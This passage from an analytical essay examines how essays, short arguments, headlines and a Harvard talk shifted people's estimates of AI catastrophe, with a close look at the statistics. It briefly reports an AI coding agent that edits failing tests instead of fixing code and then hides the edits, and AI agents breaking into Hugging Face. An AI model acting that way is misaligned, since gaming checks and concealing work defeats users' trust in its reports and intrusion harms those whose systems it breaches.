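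His critic then refined the objection, saying that people may be more willing to endorse a claim when somebody they like tries to convince them of it, even if they have no earlier rating to raise. He asked whether the result would hold up if someone "less beloved" ran the study. Alexander hoped to survey everyone again after a year, when they would have forgotten which essay they read but would still know their birth date. Two readers replied that they would certainly remember which essay they had read.

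Alexander also pointed out that his own essay had done no better overall than the others, even among people who liked his writing, which suggests that loyalty to a favourite author didn't drive the results. Politeness towards the host still could have, because readers of all four essays knew that Alexander had chosen them and wanted to see whether they worked. If readers were being polite, we'd expect the four essays to do about equally well, as they did.

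The effect after a month is harder to explain as politeness. Participants had not just finished an essay, and the one who had felt obliged to raise the scores no longer remembered the original answers. Still, anyone who remembered that the essay was about the dangers of AI knew that higher scores would please Alexander.

Carroll's essay, which the control group read, may not have been a neutral comparison. It was 733 words long, so the control group spent much less time reading than most of the other groups. One participant said the essay had lowered his estimate of AI risk by a lot, and another found in it a new reason to think that humans may be unable to simulate human-level intelligence. If it reduced some readers' concern, comparing the other essays with it overstates how persuasive those essays were.

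A commenter tried to work out how many people in each group had changed their minds:

| Text | Moved down | No change | Moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 7.2% | 29.3% | 63.5% |
| Alexander | 4.5% | 32.1% | 63.4% |
| Cantor | 4.5% | 33.6% | 61.9% |
| Cohen | 4.3% | 31.4% | 64.3% |
| Carroll (control) | 5.5% | 44.1% | 50.4% |

If these figures are right, half of the control group became more concerned after reading about something other than AI risk. So about four in five of the people who became more concerned after reading an essay on AI risk would probably have done so anyway.

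But the count is suspect. He didn't say which question he had used, and if about 60% of people had risen by at least one point on overall concern while only 5% fell, the average rise would almost certainly have been more than half a point. The 50.4% is also very close to the share of people who had no earlier rating. If his spreadsheet treated their blank answers as zeros, it would have counted all of them as moving up. In that case, hardly anyone in the control group really moved up, while roughly a quarter of those who rated AI risk before reading one of the four essays did. This explanation fits the half-point average better and makes the essays look much more effective.

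Another reader wished that Alexander had included a group with nothing to read, which would have shown how consistently people answer the same questions five minutes apart and a month apart. Any control text has content of its own, such as simulated universes in Alexander's experiment or music in a later one by AI Impacts.

### An unusual audience

Slate Star Codex had an unusual readership. About 60% of participants said they had at least a pretty good familiarity with AI risk, far more than we'd expect among the general public. The invitation had especially encouraged people who knew nothing about the subject or thought it was stupid, but these people also had the least reason to spend an hour reading about it. One reader said he was reluctant to recruit the sceptics he knew because they didn't want to read such essays or help Alexander write better ones.

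This could bias the result in either direction. Regular readers had already heard most of the arguments, so the essays might have had a larger effect on people who hadn't. But one commenter thought Alexander's readers were especially keen to appear reasonable, and that almost any well-argued position might have produced a rise as small as half a point. He doubted that the result would hold for people with no connection to the blog.

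The experiment had too few newcomers to settle this. Only about 2% of the 3,627 participants, roughly 70 people, had never heard of the debate over AI risk. That is about 15 per text. About half of those would have rated the risk before reading, so Alexander could measure a change of mind in only about seven newcomers per text.

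## The AI Impacts test of eleven arguments

Most of Alexander's readers already knew the debate about AI risk. In 2024 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Nathan Young tested much shorter arguments on Americans who hadn't sought them out. They ran four polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main poll, and published the results on 4 September in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* According to a reply on AI Impacts' blog, they recruited people through Positly, a website that finds participants for online studies, and probably required only that they be in America.

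Participants first gave their P(doom), which was how likely they thought very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short texts, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. Finally, they gave their P(doom) again.

At first Grace and Young mainly wanted to know whether the public would also find the arguments they considered weakest unconvincing. The answers to the first poll confused them, so they ran three more. They call the work a "small and scrappy poll" and say they did no careful analysis or error checking.

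### What people read

Ten of the texts were arguments that Grace and Young had written up for AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. Each argument on that list has two to four steps and one to three counterarguments.

| Name | Argument | One of the counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | We will build highly capable AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, and they will control the future | AI may not tend to have goals that are bad for us |
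| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so AI with better abilities will dominate humans | Elephants are much cleverer than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them |
| Inferiority | AI will make better decisions than people, who will hand most decisions over and lose control | People already use far superior software without losing power to it |
| Speed | AI will make events move too fast for people to steer them | AI will probably help people act faster too |
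| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic | Human values may be fairly similar |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them | Inventing a terrible weapon doesn't make its use highly likely |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how AI systems work inside, so powerful ones could go badly wrong | People have long used biological products without understanding them |
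| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition, which can lead to results that nobody wants | AI's effect on competition is unclear |
| Large impacts | AI will change the world a lot, and large changes bring large risks | Electricity also has large impacts, but nobody calls it an existential risk |
| Expert opinion | The people best placed to judge often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at around 5% | None of them has a record of forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead |

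The eleventh text was a control. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as "an argument that advanced AI technology might threaten humanity", but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. In one respect this was a better control than Alexander's, because readers who raised their estimates only because the researchers seemed to expect it would have had the same reason to raise them after reading the music text.

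### Counterarguments reversed the direction

In the first poll, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, often while saying that they found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young suspected that this was because they had included counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw the counterarguments, 21 lowered their P(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Grace and Young left the counterarguments out of the second and fourth polls, and both times the estimates went up overall. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it.

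Could these differences be luck? A sign test gives a rough idea. It ignores everyone who stayed put, and it also ignores how far the others moved. It asks how often we'd see a split at least this uneven if each person who moved were equally likely to go up or down. With counterarguments, 28 people moved and only 7 of them went up. The probability of a split that uneven in either direction is

2 × (1 + 28 + 378 + … + 1,184,040) ÷ 2²⁸ = 2 × 1,683,218 ÷ 268,435,456 ≈ 0.013.

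The sum in brackets is the number of combinations of ups and downs in which 7 or fewer of the 28 people went up, and 2²⁸ is the number of all combinations.

For the main poll, 20% and 15% of 500 people are 100 and 75, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.07, or 0.06 with a common shortcut formula. This is our own rough calculation, because Grace and Young didn't report a test, and it is sensitive to rounding. The p-value would be about 0.03 if the unrounded counts were 102 and 73, and about 0.13 if they were 98 and 77. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so the main poll is at best borderline evidence that the arguments raised people's estimates at all.

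The evidence that counterarguments matter is stronger. Among people who changed their answers, only 25% of those who saw counterarguments raised their answers, compared with 57% of those who didn't. By another rough calculation, a gap that large would arise by chance well under 1% of the time. But Grace and Young compared separate polls instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments, so something else may have differed between the polls. The evidence is also weaker because they thought of counterarguments as an explanation only after the first results had puzzled them. People changed their answers twice as often with counterarguments (70% against 35%). A different mix of answer formats could account for that, but it wouldn't easily explain why three-quarters of the changes were downward.

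A commenter on AI Impacts' blog called the reversal "embarrassing (as a human)" and suggested following each counterargument with a reply. That might flip the direction again, but the commenter guessed, more hopefully, that it would cancel out the effect of seeing that a counterargument exists and leave the effect of the argument itself.

The reversal may be reasonable. Someone who starts at 24% may have assumed that the experts who worry about AI have an overwhelming case. If she then reads four short steps followed by three unanswered objections, she learns that the case, at least as presented, is weaker than she assumed. She can therefore lower her estimate and still call the argument fairly compelling.

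One reader on the forum LessWrong thought the list's counterarguments were "consistently bad" and offered stronger ones, such as that today's AI models already understand human motivations quite well because they learn from human writing. If he is right, even poor objections lowered people's estimates. Better objections might lower them further, or people may respond to any objection, whatever its quality. To tell which, a researcher would need to vary the quality of the objections as well as their presence.

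### How far the estimates moved

In the main poll, Grace and Young found that the ten real arguments raised P(doom) by about 1.3% on average. They presumably mean percentage points, which would be a small change from the average starting estimate of 24%.

The average rise is also fragile. If the eleven texts had equal numbers of readers, about 455 people read a real argument, and their average rise of 1.3 points adds up to roughly 590 points. Six people who went from near 0% to near 100% could have produced all of it. A few people do make jumps of that kind. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut his or her P(doom) from 26% to 0%, commenting that most people expect the technology to turn out well.

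Much larger effects appear when researchers ask people directly whether an argument has changed their minds. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson had people read a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 52% then said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The articles, samples and task were all different. Asking people whether an article made them more concerned is prone to a demand effect, because they don't have to give a number before and after reading. The question also measures concern rather than probability.

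### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

Grace and Young had some people type their probability into a text box, some move a slider, and some press one of several buttons marked with ranges. Across all three methods, the median starting estimate was 11% and the mean was 24%.

Both figures are much higher than the 2% chance that the Forecasting Research Institute's college graduates gave for extinction caused by AI by 2100. But Grace and Young asked about a broader event, since they set no deadline, told people to assume very advanced AI, and included disempowerment. A reader on LessWrong, where the results also appeared, found "substantially disempowered" especially hard to interpret because its placement beside extinction implies something terrible that can't be inferred from the phrase alone.

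Grace and Young report that people gave substantially lower starting estimates with buttons than with the other two formats. Young thinks this is because the buttons for "under 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low probabilities more noticeable and more socially acceptable, and Grace agrees.

Part of the difference may come from how Grace and Young converted button presses into numbers. To calculate the average change, they replaced each range with something like its geometric mean, the square root of the product of its two ends. The button for 5 to 25% then counts as √(5 × 25), or 11.2%, so someone who would have typed 20% scores 11.2% by pressing it. Kestin and Soares would have used the midpoint, 15%. If Grace and Young coded the starting estimates the same way, the overall median of 11% may just be the value they assigned to this button, since hardly anyone would type 11%.

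People both raised and lowered their answers more often with the slider than with the other formats. Grace thinks this is because it is hard to hit the same number twice if you don't remember it. Suppose a woman means 24% both times, but the slider is equally likely to land on each of the seven whole numbers from 21% to 27%. Her two answers would match only 1 time in 7, and the other 6 times she would be counted as having changed her mind because of the argument.

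Misses like these go up as often as down, so they don't bias the average change, but they can obscure a real effect in the sign test. If 70 of the 500 people had gone up by accident and 70 had gone down by accident, the other 35 movers would have split 30 to 5 in favour of going up. That would be strong evidence of persuasion, even though the totals of 100 up and 75 down look borderline. Running the test without the slider answers would be more informative, and Grace and Young have published their data.

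Grace was surprised that people changed their answers about as often with buttons as with the text box, because each button covers a wide range and she expected buttons to miss small changes. But people tend to type round percentages, and if they think in steps of 5%, 10% and 20%, a text box may miss nearly as many small changes as buttons do.

### Ranking the arguments

The three arguments that raised P(doom) the most were human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and speed. Grace and Young describe these as cases of normal human processes getting out of hand. The next three were second species, competent non-aligned agents and inferiority, in which AI itself is the dangerous new agent. Expert opinion came last, and powerful black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics and the music text were roughly the next worst.

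The poll was too small to show whether Americans worry more about what people will do with AI than about hostile machines. If the eleven texts had equal numbers of readers, each had about 45, of whom about 16 changed their estimate. Suppose all the texts were equally effective, and typically 9 readers raised their estimate and 7 lowered it. Chance alone would still usually make one text look best, with 8 or 9 more readers going up than down, and another look worst, with about 4 more going down than up.

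The three real arguments that Grace and Young considered weakest all ranked near the bottom. If we take their description of the ranking literally, those three were among the bottom four of the ten real arguments, which would happen only 1 time in 30 if the order were random. This suggests that how much the public changed its estimates depended partly on the quality of the arguments. The evidence would be stronger if Grace and Young had published their opinions of the arguments before running the polls.

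The ratings of how compelling people found each text are much harder to trust. Every text averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the music text had the third-highest average of the eleven. Grace calls this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that arguments are more compelling than random noise and that the public can recognise this.

A reader on LessWrong replied that the music text is a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music production. He would have rated it highly for that, though it gives no reason to expect human extinction. Participants who read the question his way weren't confused. The changes in P(doom) fit his explanation, because the music text ranked third from the bottom on that measure, close to where a control text should be. Another reader concluded that the ratings of "convincingness" were effectively meaningless but that the changes in probability probably weren't.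 That seems right, although two real arguments still ranked below the music text.

### Did "5%" pull the estimates down?

Grace was surprised that expert opinion came last, because people who warn about AI often appeal to it in public. A LessWrong reader pointed out that the experts' estimate in the argument is around 5%, so people who started higher and took the experts seriously would lower their answers.

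The reported figures fit this suggestion. The median starting estimate was 11%, so more than half of participants started above 5%. A person who started at the average of 24% and moved a tenth of the way towards 5% would drop by 1.9 points, which is more than the real arguments raised estimates on average. The exact wording participants saw is uncertain, because *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), published a few weeks before the results, gave the experts' figure as "0.4% to 5%". That range should lower estimates at least as much.

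The individual answers could test this more directly. If the figure works as an anchor, people who started below 5% should have raised their answers and people who started above it should have lowered theirs. The drop should also be larger among people who used the text box or slider, since they started higher. But only about 45 people read this argument and perhaps 16 changed their answers, so very few of those who moved can have started below 5%, and even a perfect match with these predictions would be weak evidence.

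A drop towards 5% also isn't necessarily a bias. If someone who thinks the chance of doom is 24% learns that the typical expert says 5% and lowers her estimate, the argument from expert opinion has persuaded her. In that case, it came last only because Grace and Young ranked arguments by how much they raised P(doom). A reader of AI Impacts' blog noticed the underlying problem, that a 5% risk supports the claim that catastrophe is possible but not the claim that it is likely.

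Distrust of experts is another possible explanation. When LessWrong readers voted on how compelling they found the ten arguments, expert opinion also came last. One voter said that AI experts had mostly dismissed the prospect of human-level AI, and that small changes in question wording shift their forecasts by 20 years. An anchor wouldn't obviously lower those votes, since the voters weren't revising an earlier estimate. However, LessWrong readers know the field's history of failed predictions far better than most people on Positly do.

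A new experiment could separate these explanations by changing the number. The reader who first blamed the 5% proposed quoting individuals with more extreme views, such as the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with the sceptic Yann LeCun as a comparison. A simpler design would keep the same unnamed experts and randomly vary whether the text gives their estimate as 5%, as 30% or not at all. If people follow the number, 30% should raise most estimates and 5% should lower them. If they distrust experts, which figure they see should make little difference. The researcher could also show another group 5% in an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the share of songs that people write with AI, to test whether people treat the number as evidence or merely copy it.

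## News headlines about AI catastrophe, tested on 10,800 people

AI Impacts' poll was too small to show which arguments work. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested news headlines on 10,800 people in three experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They wanted to know whether warnings about catastrophe make people take AI's present harms less seriously. Those harms include biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography.

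Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe often claim that the warnings distract people from AI's current harms, which Hoes and Gilardi call the "distraction hypothesis". The hypothesis combines several claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers, for instance, whether talk of extinction feeds hype and investment in AI, and whether technology executives' part in the debate draws attention away from current harms. A survey experiment can't test those claims, but it can test whether individual readers have a limited supply of worry, so that more concern about extinction leaves less for everything else.

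### Who saw what

Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice.

| Study | Date | Participants | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability (1 to 5) |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact (1 to 10) |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability (1 to 5 and 1 to 10), likelihood and impact (1 to 10) |

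Each study had four groups. Three groups saw five headlines each, with their opening lines. The first group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, the second's about its immediate harms, and the third's about its benefits. The control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in how sensational they were.

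Participants gave ratings only after the headlines, so they had no earlier answer to repeat, or to raise out of politeness, as some of Alexander's essay readers may have done. But the control group read nothing, so a difference between it and the catastrophe group could come partly from simply having read about AI. Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had a better control for this. Field randomly gave some experts a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, and the others one of three warnings about technology.

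### Likelihood is not concern

To measure capability, people were asked how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing the described issue". This combines two questions, so someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but won't has no obvious answer. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realised that the wording might also mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so they asked about the two separately in Study 2.

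The likelihood question asked how likely each outcome was to "occur within the next ten years". The impact question asked, "How significant would be the impact of each outcome, if it were to occur?" Only the likelihood question cleanly measures perceived likelihood, though it uses a rating scale.

None of the three questions asks how worried people are. Hoes and Gilardi nonetheless describe their results as showing more "concern" about immediate risks, and in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried" about them. In Study 3, respondents rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, and AI as less capable of causing them. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects that this doesn't show which risk concerns people more. Biased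 AI already exists, so it is more likely than a catastrophe. A person could give misinformation a 10 and catastrophe a 3 and still worry more about the catastrophe.

Reading something can also affect people's fear of an event differently from their estimate of its probability. A vivid story may frighten a reader who already thought the event fairly likely, without changing her estimate. An article that calmly explains why an event is more probable than she had assumed may raise her estimate without frightening her, particularly if the event is decades away.

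Respondents rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks. If they had taken the question literally, they should have rated a threat to humanity's survival much higher than bias or job losses. Perhaps their doubts about whether such a catastrophe would happen lowered their ratings of its impact.

Still, Gilardi's reading may well be right, because surveys that do ask about concern find a similar ordering. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports an October 2025 study in which people rated 16 worries about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well ahead of the other 12 or so, which were rated about the same. Clearer Thinking, the website that ran the study, included superintelligence but described it only as AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains, which doesn't have to be a disaster.

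### What the headlines changed

The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed ratings compared with the control group. Effects are in points on the scale.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 (1 to 5) | 0.28 | Within 0.08 to 0.48 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | 0.25 | Within 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.01 |
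| | 3 (1 to 10) | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 (1 to 5) | 0.18 | Within 0.05 to 0.31 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | 0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 (1 to 10) | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | 0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | Within −0.72 to −0.12 | 0.051 |
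| | 3 (1 to 10) | 0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

We approximated the intervals from the p-values, because Hoes and Gilardi give no intervals for these effects. An unadjusted p-value of 0.04, for example, means that the effect is about 2.05 times its standard error. The effect of 0.31 therefore has a standard error of 0.31 ÷ 2.05 = 0.151, and its interval extends 1.96 × 0.151 = 0.30 points either way. An unadjusted p-value printed as 0.00 could be anything below 0.005, so in those rows the true interval lies within the range shown.

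Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and the adjusted p-values account for that number. Even if no headline had any effect, three or four of the 69 unadjusted p-values would be expected to fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI slightly more capable of causing one. The average rating rose by 0.25 on the 1 to 5 scale, as it would if one person in four moved up one step and everyone else stayed put. The effect looks smaller on the longer scale, at 3% of the scale's range compared with 6%, but the intervals are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance.

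The measure closest to P(doom) is the rated likelihood of existential risks within ten years. The article plots each group's average rating but gives no effect size. The best-documented effect is therefore on the muddled capability question, and some of it may come from readers who now think AI could destroy humanity but are no more inclined to think it will.

### Were people distracted?

Under the distraction hypothesis, people who had just read about catastrophe should have rated immediate risks lower than the control group did. Only one of the seven effects on immediate risks was in that direction, a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in Study 2. That fall narrowly missed significance after adjustment, and Study 3, which had more people, found a slight rise instead.

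By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large between those two results about once in a hundred tries or less, although picking the oddest pair from a table makes any gap look more impressive. Either of two differences between the studies might have contributed to the gap. Half of Study 2's participants were British, while Study 3's were American. Each participant in Study 2 also rated only one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, while those in Study 3 rated all of them.

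Study 3 is the better test. Judging by its intervals, the headlines are unlikely to have distracted people enough to lower any rating of immediate risks by more than about 0.2 points out of 10. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and argues that the headlines clearly raised concern about immediate risks too. The Study 1 result supports this, but none of the later increases is significant after adjustment.

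One weakness of the ratings as a test of distraction is that people can give every risk a high score even though their attention is limited. A reader might still rate biased AI as near certain but stop thinking about it. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank outcomes, which forced them to put one risk above another, but they judged the hypothesis on the ratings.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, also distinguishes individual opinions from the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He used to believe the distraction argument but now says he was wrong. He thinks the coalitions concerned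 with AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

### What preregistration and 10,800 people buy

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the studies, meaning that they filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. This matters a lot because they measured 19 outcomes, from support for a petition to feelings about AI. With that many, a researcher who chose which outcomes to report after seeing the data could probably find one that fell after people read about catastrophe and another that rose. But preregistration doesn't make a question clearer, and the capability question in Study 1 was ambiguous even though it was in the plan.

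The large sample matters most for the null results. In Study 3, the interval for the likelihood of immediate risks runs from −0.18 to 0.32. With 45 people in each group, as in AI Impacts' poll, it would run from about −1.2 to 1.4, and a finding of "no effect" could not have ruled out distraction of more than a full point.

Participants answered straight after reading, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts, however large the sample. Alexander's readers kept about two-thirds of their increase after a month, but they had read whole essays, and the effect of five headlines may be less lasting. The experiment also didn't reproduce how people normally see such warnings, which is one at a time over a year, mixed with chatbot advertisements and friends who dismiss the risk. A demand effect could also account for part of the rise.

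The experiments date from early 2024, when headlines about AI catastrophe were less familiar. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says extinction had entered the mainstream conversation by September 2026. A control group recruited today would already have seen plenty of warnings, so five more might make less difference. A smaller difference wouldn't mean that warnings fail to persuade people, because earlier ones would already have affected the control group before the study began.

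### Longer reading, and other messages

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people much more to read. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and randomly assigned each to one of five packets of articles. Four packets explained AI neutrally, with or without language that makes machines sound human. The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Of the 100 people assigned to it, 97 passed the comprehension test.

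Those 97 became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which here compare how probable the answers were if the packet changed people's views with how probable they were if it didn't. The Bayes factor was about 37 for safety testing and about 147,000 for societal impact. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed views about humans losing control of AI, a question much closer to P(doom) than the other two.

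Hou and colleagues assigned people to groups at random but compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, so the random assignment strengthens the result less than it seems to. For safety testing and loss of control, they also asked different questions before and after the reading, so that nobody would see the same one twice. If the second set was easier or harder to agree with, average answers would shift regardless of what people read. The other four groups answered the same two sets, so subtracting their shift would remove this problem, and Hou and colleagues have published the data. The result on societal impact is more reliable because that question was the same both times.

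The four neutral packets help test the common suspicion that human-sounding language is what alarms people about headlines. Articles saying that nobody knows how AI systems "think" had about the same effect on fears of losing control as versions that avoided such words. This is consistent with content mattering more than phrasing, at least after one sitting.

Making the danger sound closer may not do much to raise concern either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and a co-author told randomly chosen groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the earlier dates weren't significantly more alarmed. But losing a job is a familiar misfortune, and people may react differently to a date for something that could kill them.

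A message's tone can affect beliefs and policy views differently. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x risk* compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages, and asked participants to rate the risk from 1 to 7 and estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe within 5 and 10 years. The fearful message raised perceived risk the most on both measures, but the hopeful one raised support for regulation the most. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, written with two campaign organisations, likewise argues that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation.

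Real events may persuade people more than predictions do. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that warnings from the heads of AI companies convinced liberals but not conservatives. When the consultancy replaced them with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, it saw a "sizable persuasive effect". However, Engagious tested the two scripts weeks apart, and the full story of the break-in came out in between, so the news may explain part of the effect.

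The surveys that give an answer in percentages had no control group. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* covers ten of them, each with 50 people who estimated the chance of human extinction from AI before and after reading an article or watching a video. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. That 6.8-point rise is about five times what AI Impacts found for short arguments. *AI x risk in the news* reports rises of about 4 to 11 points for different news items. Some of these increases may come from asking people the same question twice.

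## A Harvard talk on superintelligence, surveyed before and after

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at the Harvard Science Center about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, and wants the development of superintelligence to stop. He gave a 13-minute talk, held a 35-minute two-sided conversation with Greg Kestin, Harvard's associate director of science education, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people came. The first survey had 129 respondents and the second had 113, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

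The audience heard a much fuller case than readers of five headlines. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), Soares argued that developers train AI systems without knowing what goes on inside them. Training rewards a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and a system can satisfy the stand-in while missing the goal. His example was a coding agent that is told to fix a faulty program and instead changes the tests the program fails. When the user complains, the agent apologises and sometimes changes the tests again, hiding the change better. Soares argued that a more capable system with misdirected drives could improve its own code until nobody could control it.

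The main question was how likely advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies proceeded "largely unimpeded by external intervention". People chose one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5 to 20%, 20 to 40%, 40 to 60%, 60 to 80%, 80 to 95%, or above 95%. They also used five-point scales to say how confident they were in their estimate and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority.

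The "unimpeded" clause suits the book, whose argument is also conditional. Soares complained, The Tech reports, that people take the title to mean we are doomed and overlook the "If" at the start. Suppose a listener concludes that unimpeded companies would almost certainly destroy us (97.5%), that the risk is only 5% if governments step in, and that there is an 80% chance they will. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 97.5% + 0.8 × 5% = 23.5%, but she should tick the highest range because the question assumes companies are unimpeded. The survey therefore doesn't measure P(doom), and an effective speech about the need for regulation could raise her answer while lowering her P(doom).

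### Who changed their answers

Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. The results depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the subject.

| Group | Up | Same | Down | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6.4 points |
| Little familiarity | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Self-described experts (10 people) | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

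In the groups between these two, upward moves also became less common as familiarity increased. Only one person had heard nothing about the topic before.

The mean shifts reflect modest individual changes, typically of one answer range up or down. In the group with little familiarity, the mean rose by 12 points. Since 60% of people changed their answers, their estimates rose by an average of 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 points, the distance between the midpoints of neighbouring ranges in the middle of the scale. The experts' mean fell by 4 points because two people lowered their estimates by about 20 points each.

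Two people are far too few to show that the event made experts less worried. It is more informative that none of the ten experts raised their estimates. If familiarity made no difference and the 29 upward moves were spread at random among the 89 people, the chance that none of the ten experts would move up is only about 1.5%. Across the whole sample, Kestin and Soares found a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and the change in people's estimates, so the evidence for the pattern doesn't come only from the experts.

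It also fits Alexander's experiment, where the essays seem to have raised concern more among readers who knew less about AI risk. But newcomers are also the most likely to answer the first survey with little thought, and perhaps the most likely to defer to the speaker, so a steeper rise among them doesn't prove that the arguments persuaded them.

### Why the median leapt by 20 points

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the event sound remarkably persuasive. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

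Kestin and Soares coded each range as its midpoint, so every answer became 2.5%, 12.5%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 87.5% or 97.5%. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer in order, so it must be one of those seven numbers. If the median starts at 50%, the smallest possible increase is to 70%.

One person could cause the whole jump in the median. Suppose 44 of the 89 people start at 60% or higher, and the next highest person believes the chance is 59% and ticks 50%. She is 45th from the top, so her answer is the median. After the talk she believes 61% and ticks 70%, which raises the median to 70%. Her belief has risen by 2 points, the median by 20, and the mean by 20 ÷ 89, or about 0.2.

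In reality 29 people moved up, so the change in the room was certainly larger than that. How much larger depends on where people were within their ranges, which nobody recorded. We can get a smoother estimate by assuming that people are spread evenly across each range. Suppose the middle person was 20th from the bottom among 25 people in the 40 to 60% range, which is about 56%, and then 5th from the bottom among 25 people in the 60 to 80% range, which is about 64%. The median would have risen by 8 points instead of 20. These head counts are invented, but they show that a jump from 50% to 70% is compatible with a fairly modest shift.

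The mean is the better summary here. The coding distorts individual changes of mind too, but with 89 people these errors should partly cancel out. The rise of 6.4 points is close to the 6.8 points in the ten small surveys of people who read an article or watched a video about extinction from AI. But those people started at an average of 13.5%, so their rise was proportionally much larger.

### How strong is 3,734 to 1?

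Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the change in people's estimates. A likelihood ratio, like a Bayes factor, measures how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. One can reproduce the number from the 35 people who changed their answers, ignoring the 54 who didn't.

Under the first hypothesis, the event pushed people in no particular direction, so each person who moved was equally likely to go up or down. The probability of any particular sequence of 29 ups and 6 downs is then (1/2)³⁵. Under the second, each mover had a 29 in 35 chance of going up, or about 83%. Dividing one probability by the other gives

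(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

The 83% comes from the same data it is then used to explain, and it is the value that gives the highest possible ratio, 3,734. To take an extreme example, if a fair coin lands heads three times in a row, that result is eight times as likely under the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads as under the hypothesis that it is fair, but hardly anyone would have proposed the first hypothesis before seeing the tosses.

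Someone who had named a figure in advance would probably have missed 83% and got a lower ratio:

| Assumed chance that a mover goes up | Ratio against an even chance |
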